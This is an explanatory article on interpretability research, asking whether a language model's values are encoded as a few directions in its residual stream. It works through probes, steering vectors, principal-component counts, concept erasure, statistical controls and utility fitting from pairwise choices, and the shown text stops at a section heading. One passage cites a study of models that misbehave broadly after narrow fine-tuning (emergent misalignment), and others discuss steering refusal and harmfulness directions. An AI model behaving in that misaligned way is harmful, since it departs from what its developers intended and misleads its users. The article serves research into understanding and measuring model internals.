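# Are a language model's values encoded in a few directions that persist across its layers?

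## What does it mean to say that a model's values are directions in its activations?

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers call the intermediate lists activations. Each list holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. In the past few years, researchers have found that the position of this point often varies with something we would ordinarily call a value: which of two tasks the model picks, whether it rates an act as good or bad, how strongly its answer expresses benevolence, or what sort of character it is playing.

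Researchers often summarize such a finding by saying that the value "is a direction" in activation space. The strongest reading is that one number per token, calculated the same way at every layer, captures everything in the model that bears on the value. Anyone could then monitor the value with a weighted sum of the activations and change it by adding a vector to them. The weakest reading is that some weighted sum, at some layer, correlates with some behaviour on some test set. Most published results fall between these two readings, and working out where takes a little linear algebra.

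### One running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A lookup table supplies its starting value, h_0, and each layer then adds an update. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split the update into two additions: an attention block contributes information gathered from this and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block contributes the result of processing the one position on its own. Writing u_l for everything that layer l adds, the vector after L layers is

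h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L

In this formula, each layer adds to the sum without moving or re-coding what it already contains. Suppose that layer 5 of a toy model with three-dimensional activations adds (0, 2, 0), and that later layers change only the first and third coordinates. The 2 then stays in the second coordinate through to the output, and can be read the same way at layer 6, at layer 30 and at the output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes information in the stream as staying in its part of the space until some layer actively deletes it. The space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in big ones, while a single attention head often works in 64 or 128, so different heads can write to separate regions without disturbing each other.

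That makes it plausible, but not necessary, that a direction means the same thing at many depths. Elhage and colleagues expected the stream to be crowded, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They saw hints that some neurons and heads clear out old contents by adding the negative of what they read. A later layer can also read a signal along one direction and write its result along another. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) cites earlier findings that early layers group tokens by surface form and late layers work in the space of the token about to be output, and it notes that the vector grows longer with depth. Since each block rescales its input, a contribution of fixed size has less influence in later layers. *Disentangling Representation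 Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) bases its analysis on the distinction between the part of each update that reinforces the stream's existing direction and the part that turns it into perpendicular subspaces.

Single coordinates would be simpler to discuss than directions, but in theory no coordinate has any special meaning, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every weight matrix to match, and get the same model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tried this on a small transformer and found that its performance hardly changed. In practice, a few coordinates do stand out. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values, which the paper provisionally attributed to the optimizer used in training. These outliers make directions harder to compare, since a handful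 of very large coordinates can dominate the comparison.

### Measuring and changing a direction

In this example, the toy model's activations average (4, 5, 1) over a set of kind remarks and (1, 1, 1) over a set of cruel ones. The table applies the standard operations to these two averages and to another activation, h = (2, 1, 5). The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of v · v.

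| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | v = average of one class − average of the other | (4, 5, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (3, 4, 0) |
| Direction (a vector of length 1) | d = v / ‖v‖ | ‖v‖ = 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Projection, giving a score | s = d · h | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2 |
| Cosine similarity | cos(p, q) = p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) | d with (0, 1, 0): 0.8; d with (0, 0, 1): 0 |
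| Linear probe | prediction = w · h + c | w = (0, 1, 0), c = −3: the kind average gets +2, the cruel average −2 |
| Steering | h′ = h + αd | α = 5 gives (5, 5, 5), with score 7 |
| Projection removal | h′ = h − (d · h)d | (0.8, −0.6, 5), with score 0 |

A difference-in-means direction is the average activation over one set of examples minus the average over another, so it requires no fitting. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, computes one at every layer from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses. It averages within each response first, so that long responses do not outweigh short ones. The subtraction keeps every difference between the two averages, relevant or not, and the paper warns that its direction may partly encode content or style. Each direction is also a single vector at a single layer,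 as *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) stresses, and does not show how the distinction formed across the surrounding layers.

A probe can pick up features other than the one it is meant to detect, because fitting its weights to labels rewards any feature that correlates with the label. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a probe for French text, which could also pick up maleness if the French passages in the data were disproportionately about men.

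In the table both the probe and the difference-in-means direction separate kind from cruel, but they are different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that they are also different kinds of object. A steering vector is a displacement that one adds to an activation, while a probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number. Suppose one changes the units of the second coordinate so that all its values double. The displacement (3, 4, 0) becomes (3, 8, 0), but the probe's weight on that coordinate has to halve to keep its readings the same. The cosine between the two rises from 0.80 to 0.94, although only the units have changed. Park and colleagues had already shown that training does not determine which units are right, since a family of such changes to the final-layer vectors leaves the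 model's predicted probabilities identical, provided that the vectors for the output words change to match. A reported cosine therefore depends on an assumed geometry, usually Euclidean.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. It comes from 2013 work on word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". A 2022 paper on toy models gave the hypothesis its modern wording. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

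Those papers do not all mean the same thing by this claim. In the strong version, every feature is a linear direction, which counterexamples have refuted. In the weak version, some features are linear directions. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak version is close to irrefutable, because success with one feature in one model implies nothing about other features or models. They want every claim tied to a specific model, a place in the network, an exact definition of the feature and a dataset.

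Whether a linear probe finds a direction can depend on how its labels are defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. The activations encoded the stones linearly, but as mine or yours rather than black or white. A search for an honesty direction could fail in the same way if its pair of labels were badly chosen.

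The theory also covers less than its frequent citation suggests. Park and colleagues' theorems concern the last layer, immediately before the output. Lee and colleagues object to extending them to earlier layers, where much of the research on value directions is done.

In 2024 the live dispute was whether a feature has to be one-dimensional. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let a feature take values in several dimensions and asked when such a feature is only a bundle of simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, so that at least one of these holds:

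- a and b are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), as the latitude and longitude of place names might be;
- the values fall into non-overlapping parts, one of them lower-dimensional, so that the two pieces never occur together, as with a separate marker for each breed of dog.

If no rotation and shift achieves either split, the feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional.

The days of the week are a well-known example of a concept that no single direction can capture. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle, so in a suitable plane day k sits near (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Projecting the circle onto the line through its center and Monday gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score. Tilting the line slightly towards Tuesday breaks the tie, but Sunday then falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

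Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it completed 31 correctly. Then, at early layers, they replaced the model's point on the circle with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. This shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. Positions between the days are also meaningful, since "very early" on a given day lands slightly towards the day before. But GPT-2 has the same circle and completed only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so the presence of a circle is by itself weak evidence that a model uses it. The search found few other interpretable examples, and the researchers could not say whether the models contain few or the method missed them.

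Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledged that the earlier definition had combined two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning that features combine by addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector. The circle of weekdays needs two dimensions, but it lies in a flat plane, so it still behaves linearly. Olah considered linear behaviour much more important, since most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. If one direction proved too few to represent a value, linear methods would therefore still be usable, but a single score could not summarise the value.

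### Four things called "values"

Geometry alone cannot settle what a direction is a direction *of*, and "value" has at least four meanings in this research.

- Choices between options. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits a probe to how strongly a model prefers each task, and calls the probe's direction the preference vector.
- Good-or-bad judgments. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) looks at activations while a model evaluates things, and asks whether "good" and "true" share an axis.
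- Expression of named human values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) takes the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which arranges them in a circle with benevolence near universalism and across from achievement, and finds directions for each of them.
- Character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) subtracts the average activation of many role-played characters from that of the default assistant, and compares the result with 240 trait vectors. "Transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, "enigmatic" and "subversive" towards the other.

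These four can differ within a single reply. A model playing a charming thief might choose to plan a burglary, rate burglary as wrong when asked, write in a way that expresses achievement, and come across as dramatic throughout. A direction that tracks one of these does not necessarily track the others.

*The Value Axis* (2026) uses "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, which is none of the four. Its axis tracks whether the model's current attempt is on course to succeed. Models can also mix different kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated sentences for grammar or economic value, and their ratings correlated with how moral the content was (0.48 on average) and how pleasant it was (0.28 on average). A direction built from a model's "good" and "bad" answers may therefore combine several of these.

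### What "low-dimensional" and "persistent" can mean

A value can be low-dimensional in three senses. It can be readable from one direction d, meaning that the score along d predicts the choice, judgment or trait. It can be controllable by one direction, meaning that adding multiples of d changes the behaviour. Or it can be wholly contained in a few directions, meaning that projecting them out removes everything that predicts or drives the value. "A few" usually refers to the number of perpendicular axes needed to account for most of the variance. These claims correspond roughly to what Park and colleagues call the measurement, intervention and subspace notions of linear representation. They proved that the three can be unified under a suitable choice of geometry, at the last layer and for concepts that one can vary in isolation. Outside those conditions, each claim needs its own evidence.

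A value can be readable from one direction without being stored only there. Suppose a model stores the same verdict twice, so that approval is (1, 1, 0) and disapproval is (−1, −1, 0). The first coordinate is enough to tell them apart, but deleting it loses no information about the verdict because the second coordinate is identical. Real models can look much like this. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) built an axis for pleasantness in Qwen3-4B from short emotional stories, then trained a probe on the model's full activations to distinguish positive from negative film reviews. The probe ranked a random positive review above a random negative one 90.9% of the time. After the researchers projected out the axis, a newly trained probe did so 90.7% of the time. That drop was larger than the drop from removing random directions, so the axis did carry sentiment, but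 nearly everything a probe could use was also present elsewhere. Training a new probe is essential to this test because the old one could fail just from losing the direction it used, even if other directions still carried the information.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) cautions that a direction that predicts an attribute may merely correlate with it and play no part in producing the model's behaviour. The paper therefore also removes its axis while the model runs and measures the effect on accuracy. Even a direction that does affect behaviour may not hold all the model's information about the attribute. In their weekday experiment, Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because other parts of it might carry a backup copy of the day.

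Persistence across layers can likewise mean three things. The strictest claim is that the direction itself stays the same, so the vectors estimated at layers 10 and 20 have a cosine near 1. A looser claim is that several directions rotate together, which preserves the angles between them. For example, suppose two values point along (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) at layer 10, and along (0, 1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) at layer 20. Each value's direction at layer 20 is perpendicular to its direction at layer 10, but the cosine between the two values is 0.6 at both layers. A third claim is that steering at either layer changes the model's behaviour in the same way, regardless of how similar the vectors are.

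In practice, directions do change between layers. *The Value Axis* found a sharp change after layer 13 in Qwen3-8B, where the directions before that point are nearly perpendicular to those after it. Yao and colleagues therefore object to estimating a direction at one layer and reusing it at another merely because both vectors have the same number of entries.

Whether a direction found at one layer also works at another can depend on how the researcher found it. Engels and colleagues located the weekday circle at layer 8 of Mistral 7B in two ways. They fitted a probe to the main axes of variation, and they also used a plane found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a large dictionary of components, only a few of which are active at once. To measure the effect of substituting one day for another, they subtracted the substituted day's score from the original day's, so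 a negative number meant that the intervention had succeeded. At layer 8, the probe gave −2.58 and the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01. When both were applied at layer 6 without refitting, the probe gave 0.03 and the plane gave −2.32.

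## How are dimensions counted, and when is a small count uninformative?

Researchers count the directions behind a value in three main ways. Some collect a set of vectors and count its principal components. Others count the directions that can steer a behaviour on their own. A third method is to remove a direction, retrain a probe on what remains, and repeat until the probe fails. Each method can give a small count for reasons that have little to do with the model.

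A linear probe for a single number always yields one direction, however the model stores the information, because its prediction is w · h + c and there is only one w. It would yield one direction even if the labels were random. The probe is evidence of low dimensionality only if it performs about as well on new data as a predictor that can use more directions.

The number of contrasts also limits how many dimensions a study can find. Each difference in means is one vector, and k such vectors span at most k dimensions, so a study with three contrasts cannot show that a value occupies four. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* built its pleasantness axis from the average activations for nine emotions, which span at most eight dimensions once centred. The first component explained 41–58% of the variance between the emotions, depending on the model. That is far more than the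 12.5% that each of eight equal components would explain, but it leaves roughly half of that variance outside the axis.

### Principal components and thresholds

To count principal components, one usually subtracts the average from a set of vectors and finds the perpendicular axes along which they vary most. Let λ_1, λ_2, … be the variances along those axes, in descending order. The effective dimension at 90% is the smallest m for which λ_1 + … + λ_m is at least 90% of the total variance.

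The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and changing it changes the count a lot. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much of a layer's space the activations for 500 harmless queries occupy, averaged over four models. Covering 90% of the variance took 14.2% of the dimensions, covering 95% took 26.6%, and covering 99% took 59.0%. The count also depends on the number of queries. At the 95% threshold, the share of dimensions rose from 4.0% with 10 queries to 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. The paper reasonably takes this slow growth as a sign that harmless queries share their main directions. But the share was still rising at 500 queries, so none of these figures is a definitive dimension for the set.

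The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

PR = (λ_1 + λ_2 + …)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + …)

The participation ratio is 5 for five equal variances and about 1.2 for variances of 0.9 and 0.1. The few very large coordinates found in many models can distort this measure. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports ratios of 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of activations, which make these models look almost one-dimensional. After rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, the ratios were 39 and 89. Sample size also limits the count, since 64 centred samples span at most 63 dimensions.

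Parallel analysis replaces the arbitrary threshold with a comparison to noise. It generates many random datasets of the same size and keeps only the components that exceed, say, the 95th percentile of their random counterparts. Sharma and Basnet (2026), in *Beyond Unidimensionality*, applied it to expert ratings of 9,669 footballers on 28 attributes. Four components passed, although the first held 40.6% of the variance, which might suggest a single "quality" dimension. The first alone explained only 26–30% of the variance in the players' overall ratings, against 81% for all 28 attributes. The four together held 77.5% of the variance in the attributes and every later component was small, so a 90% threshold would have kept at least nine.

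### Six directions, with and without centring

Suppose a researcher fits one direction for each of six moral concerns, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.25. Without centring, each principal component's share of the total comes from the eigenvalues of the 6 × 6 table of dot products, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0.25 everywhere else. One eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25, and the other five are 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. They add up to 6, so the first component holds 2.25/6 = 37.5% of the total and each of the others holds 12.5%. The first five together hold 87.5%, so all six are needed to reach a 90% threshold.

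Subtracting the average of the six vectors deletes exactly the part they have in common. The 2.25 becomes 0, and the five eigenvalues of 0.75 are all that remain. Each is now 20% of the total, so four components reach 80% and the threshold returns 5. The same calculation for other shared cosines gives:

| Cosine between every pair | First component, uncentred | Count at 90%, uncentred | First component, centred | Count at 90%, centred |
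|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 6 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 91.7% | 1 | 20% | 5 |

The centred count is 5 whether the six directions are perpendicular or nearly identical. Six random directions also give about 5, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Nearly identical directions have a much larger shared part than perpendicular ones, but centring removes it.

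*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an effective dimension of 5 at every layer for six moral directions, and acknowledges that 5 is the maximum possible after centring. The paper still treats this count as ruling out a collapse onto one direction. The bottom row of the table shows that the count cannot rule this out, although the low cosines between the six directions can do so.

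### A moral subspace of 385 dimensions

Large counts can be uninformative too. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for a moral subspace in OLMo-3-7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. One approach was to take many pairs of texts, one morally loaded and one neutral, subtract the activations within each pair, pool the differences and apply a 0.90 threshold. This gave 385 dimensions.

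Those 385 dimensions did not distinguish moral directions from others. When the paper projected a refusal direction, a persona direction and random directions onto the subspace, all of them kept 0.7 to 0.8 of their length. A direction drawn uniformly from the whole space would keep only about √(385/4096) ≈ 0.31, so the random directions were presumably drawn to match the activations' pattern of variance, as elsewhere in the paper. Such directions lie mostly where the activations vary a lot, as did the "moral" subspace.

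Two matched sentences differ in much besides their morality. For example, a story about a driver who helps a fallen cyclist and one about a driver who waits at a traffic light also differ in their events and wording. Every pair adds its own such differences. The component sizes had no natural break, with the first four at 31, 18, 15 and 14 and the rest gradually shrinking, so the count was just the number of components needed to reach 90% of the total.

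The paper got better results by averaging first, computing one moral-minus-neutral mean difference for each of three datasets: short stories about everyday conduct, fables, and statements of commonsense ethics. These three vectors span three dimensions, but that count is uninformative because any three linearly independent vectors do. A more useful test projected each dataset's direction onto the span of the other two. The directions kept 0.52 to 0.64 of their length, while 95% of matched random directions kept less than about 0.26, so the datasets do share something. What they share may not be purely moral, however, because the persona direction kept 0.51, barely less than the lowest of the moral directions.

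Variance is also a poor guide to what a model uses. In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and measured the effect on the model's moral judgment. Swapping only the highest-variance moral component reproduced 5% of the effect of a full swap, while swapping the top 16 reproduced 66%.

### Counting the directions that steer

Several different directions can change the same behaviour when added to a model's activations, so finding one that works does not show that it is the only one. Consider a toy model with two-dimensional activations whose tendency to be polite is 2h_1 + h_2. Adding (1, 0), (0.5, 1) or (0, 2) raises politeness by 2, and the first and last of these are perpendicular. A researcher could therefore report one steering direction or two perpendicular ones, depending on when they stopped searching, even though the model computes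 politeness with a single weighted sum.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that behaviour may not identify a unique steering vector. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector v on the output is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each coordinate of the activation. If some nonzero vector v_0 has no effect on the output, so that Jv_0 = 0, then J(v + v_0) = Jv. The vectors v and v + v_0 therefore steer equally well, and no behavioural test could determine which one the model actually uses. Any multiple of v_0 can be added in the same way, so there are infinitely many such alternatives.

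Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they compared steering with a mean-difference vector against steering with the same vector plus a random perpendicular one, for five traits such as formality and truthfulness. The outputs differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the added vector had length 1 and the original was not rescaled to match, so the addition may have been tiny relative to the original. They also compared the mean-difference vector with the first principal component and again found small differences, even for a pair with a cosine of −0.54. Two vectors that point in largely opposite directions should not both make a text more positive. More likely, neither had much effect, which these comparisons could not detect because they compared the two vectors with each other and not with no steering.

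*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that different directions can steer the same behaviour. It tests steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven moved behaviour the intended way on average, although the vectors often pointed in different directions. The effect varied a lot between samples, and on many it was the reverse of the intended one. Steering worked better when the activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions. That agreement is a better indicator of whether a behaviour has a coherent direction than the average effect of steering is.

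A failure to steer is equally hard to interpret. *Nine Emotion Centroids* could read pleasantness from an axis in the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, but adding that axis changed the sentiment of generated text only in Llama and Mistral. Qwen therefore has one direction if counted by reading and none if counted by steering with that axis.

### Removing a direction and retraining

The third method counts how many removals it takes to reduce a freshly trained probe to guessing. For a yes-or-no label, one well-chosen removal always suffices if the probe is linear. *LEACE* (2023) sets out the condition: no linear classifier can recover the label exactly when the edited activations have zero covariance with it. If a fraction p of the examples has label 1, with average activation μ_1, and the rest have label 0, with average μ_0, that covariance is

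p(1 − p)(μ_1 − μ_0)

This is a single vector, a multiple of the difference in means. Projecting it out makes every linear classifier fail on those data, as *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also notes. A linear probe retrained on the same data after this removal is therefore mathematically guaranteed to perform at chance, and the count of one would be the same for any binary label in any model.

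Other ways of choosing the direction give much larger counts. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier, removes its weight vector from the activations, trains a new classifier on the result, and repeats. Let z be +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, let n be irrelevant noise, and let the activation be (z + n, n). The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves z. Removing that direction turns the activation into (z/2 + n, z/2 + n), from which a new classifier can still predict z better than chance. INLP therefore needs two removals, although only the first coordinate of the original activation depends on z. Removing the mean difference, which lies along that coordinate, leaves (0, n), which contains no information about z. INLP would also need only one removal if the researcher first re-expressed the activation as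 (z, n), which loses no information.

*Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) makes this case in general. The count also depends on how the researcher trains the probe and when they stop, so the paper denies that the count can give a dimension independent of coordinates. This matters beyond toy examples because the original INLP paper described protected attributes, such as gender, as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions, and later researchers have treated such counts as measurements of how widely a model distributes a variable.

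*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied two methods of removing directions to the signal that tracks whether a model's answer is correct. It scored probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example outranks a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The first method searches for the most damaging direction, and removing that one direction lowered the AUC to about 0.5 in all five models, including from 0.941 to 0.479 in Llama-3B. The second method, INLP, left the AUC in Llama-3B at 0.73 after 32 rounds. The signal therefore has one dimension or more than 32, depending on the method.

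Information may remain even when linear probes fail completely. If approval and disapproval have the same average but approval is more spread out, no straight line separates them, but a probe that squares its inputs can. *MANCE* (2026) addresses this by removing two more directions after the linear erasure, the ones along which the spread of the two classes differs most. It then searches for any remaining nonlinear information.

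### Two tests of the pleasantness axis

In Qwen3-4B, the valence axis alone separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUC of 0.832. But *A Shared Valence Axis* reports that removing this axis lowered a retrained probe's AUC only from 0.909 to 0.907. That drop was 9.8 standard deviations larger than the drop from removing random directions, so a highly statistically significant effect can still be tiny.

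*Nine Emotion Centroids*, a later paper from the same research programme, seems to report the opposite. It removed the axis at every layer and every token while the model ran, and then classified the reviews with a probe that it had trained on the unaltered activations:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing the axis | Average change from removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
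| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.96% | 82.45% | −0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.40% | 68.58% | −0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.61% | 50.46% | −0.08 points |

The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Retraining the probe shows whether any linear probe can still recover sentiment, while keeping the old probe shows whether that probe depended on the axis. If a model stores the same sentiment information in two coordinates, deleting the one that the old probe reads cuts its accuracy to 50%, but a new probe can read the other and make no mistakes.

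The old probe could also fail because its cut-off no longer suits the activations. Projecting out an axis sets every score along it to 0, which shifts all the activations in the same direction if typical scores were far from 0. With its cut-off fixed, the probe could then put nearly every review in one class, even if it still ranked them in roughly the right order. Accuracy would drop to about 50%, as in Qwen3-8B, but the shift would not affect AUC, which depends only on ranking. The published figures do not show whether this happened.

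*Nine Emotion Centroids* suggests that the drop in Qwen3-8B was so large because no redundant earlier copy of the axis remained, but without a retrained probe this is a guess. It could be right, since the two papers tested different models and the later one intervened at every layer, which also changes what subsequent layers compute. Removing the axis at every layer, as the later paper did, and retraining the probe on the resulting activations would test this explanation. Asking the model itself to classify the reviews would test whether its own behaviour depends on the axis, which neither of these probe tests addresses.

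### Controls

Researchers can avoid most of these mistakes by making a comparison that could have contradicted their claim. The most common comparison, with random directions, is a weaker test than it looks because a random direction in a space of d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any fixed direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed concept directions from 29 models and found that this suppressed the separation between classes 2,552 times as much as removing a typical random direction. The paper points out that the random baseline reflects the number of dimensions more than anything about the concept. Removing the concept direction eliminated 66.3% of the separation on average, which is a more informative result.

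When a researcher removes many directions, the random control has to remove equally many. *Refit the Probe* (2026) erased up to 256 of the 768 dimensions in small language models trained on formal puzzles. On one puzzle, removing the relevant directions from Pythia-160M reduced performance by 71% in relative terms, compared with 2% for random ones. On another, removing 256 random directions reduced performance by 42%, because deleting a third of a layer's dimensions does damage whichever ones are chosen.

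Random directions that match the activations' covariance are a harder test, sometimes too hard. Reblitz-Richardson's paper on calibration found that in Qwen2.5-7B, a direction had to keep more than 0.92 of its length when projected onto a moral subspace to beat 95% of these random directions, so hardly any direction could have stood out. In OLMo-3, at the last token before the model's reply, known moral directions kept only 0.40 to 0.47 of their length, while random ones reached 0.56. A low score there cannot show that a direction has no moral content, because known moral directions also score low. A test needs a direction known to have moral content as well as random ones.

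Random controls can also overturn a steering result. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a harmfulness direction had appeared to reverse 23% of its replies. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the experiment and added 20 random directions of the same length as controls. This time the harmfulness direction reversed no replies, while the random directions, at their 95th percentile, reversed 61% or 83%, depending on the steering strength. Most of the replies had been close to the boundary, where any large push could reverse them.

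A linear probe can almost always split 64 examples in a 2,048-dimensional space perfectly, however the labels are assigned, so it can fit its training data by memorising. Training the same probe on shuffled labels and testing it on new examples shows what score to expect when there is nothing to find. A probe trained on the real labels has to beat that score on the same new examples, with the same search over layers and settings for both.

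A text-only baseline tests whether the label is obvious from the words. A small general-purpose sentence encoder, with no access to Qwen3-4B's activations, classified the film reviews with an AUC of 0.793, against 0.832 for the valence axis. Most of the axis's success therefore shows that the reviews' sentiment is obvious from their text, and only the remaining gap might reflect something more. The axis did depend on meaning. When *A Shared Valence Axis* replaced the content words in its nine stories with invented ones and kept the grammar, the resulting axis scored about 0.52.

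Finally, a direction for a value should work on topics that weren't used to find it. If all the "good" training examples concern charity and all the "bad" ones concern theft, a probe can succeed just by telling those two topics apart. A random split puts the same topics in both the training and test sets, so whole topics have to be held out. The valence axis, built from invented stories, reached AUCs between 0.80 and 0.94 on four other collections of reviews and social media posts. A toxicity axis built the same way reached only 0.59 on real online comments. The paper suggests that either toxicity needs more than one direction or the model-written stories were too mild to resemble real abuse. A count of dimensions would be informative only if the first explanation is correct.

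## Do a model's preferences between options lie along one direction?

Preferences are easier to measure than most of the things called values, because researchers can offer a model two options and record which one it picks. Since each choice compares two options and a probe is trained to predict a number for a single option, researchers usually convert thousands of choices into one score per option, called its utility. They then train the probe to predict the utilities.

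### From choices to utilities

A random-utility model assumes that each option x has an average utility μ_x, that noise shifts this value every time the option comes up, and that the chooser takes whichever option is higher at that moment. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use the Thurstonian version, in which the noise follows a normal distribution with variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is then

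P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If the model chose x over y n_xy times, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, the sum of n_xy log P(x over y) over all ordered pairs.

Suppose a model chooses 100 times between each pair of three tasks: solving an equation, writing a poem and drafting a scam email. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the denominator in the formula be 1.

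| Choice | Times out of 100 | Difference in utility | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation over poem | 69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Poem over scam email | 84 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Equation over scam email | 93 | 1.5 | 0.93 |

Utilities of 0.5 for the equation, 0 for the poem and −1 for the scam email reproduce all three rows. Their log-likelihood is −131, compared with −208 if all three tasks had the same utility. Adding 10 to every utility would give the same fit, because the formula uses only the differences between them.

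The model's choices could easily have failed to fit a single utility scale. Differences of 0.5 and 1.0 mean that the equation's utility must exceed the scam email's by 1.5, so if the model had chosen the equation over the scam email only 60 times out of 100, no utilities could have matched all the data. In the worst case, it would choose the equation over the poem, the poem over the scam email, and the scam email over the equation, each 70 times out of 100. The best fit would then give all three tasks the same utility and predict a 50% chance for every choice. Because a utility scale has one dimension by construction, a poor fit indicates that one dimension can't describe the choices.

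Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented the options in both orders. To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, they started with a random selection, then concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models, and in the largest ones the chance that three sampled preferences formed a cycle fell below 1%.

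A good fit is less remarkable than it sounds, however. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that when a model answers with a single token, its ordinary sampling rule is a random-utility model. The model gives each token a score u, called its logit, and samples so that P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), where τ is the temperature setting. Adding a certain kind of random noise, scaled by τ, to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total would give exactly the same probabilities. Every model therefore has utilities within a single question, so the test is whether those utilities stay the same from one question to the next.

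Buchanan and Foster tested this with choices between investments that differed in return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to another place in the list could change its utility, and adding a third, plainly inferior investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. The order of the fitted utilities is therefore more trustworthy than the distances between them, which is a problem because a probe has to predict both.

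It is also unclear how much these preferences matter outside the choice format. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) found that models' preferences reliably predicted their advice but did not consistently affect their task performance, with no evidence of any effect on complex tasks for agents.

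### Reading utilities from activations

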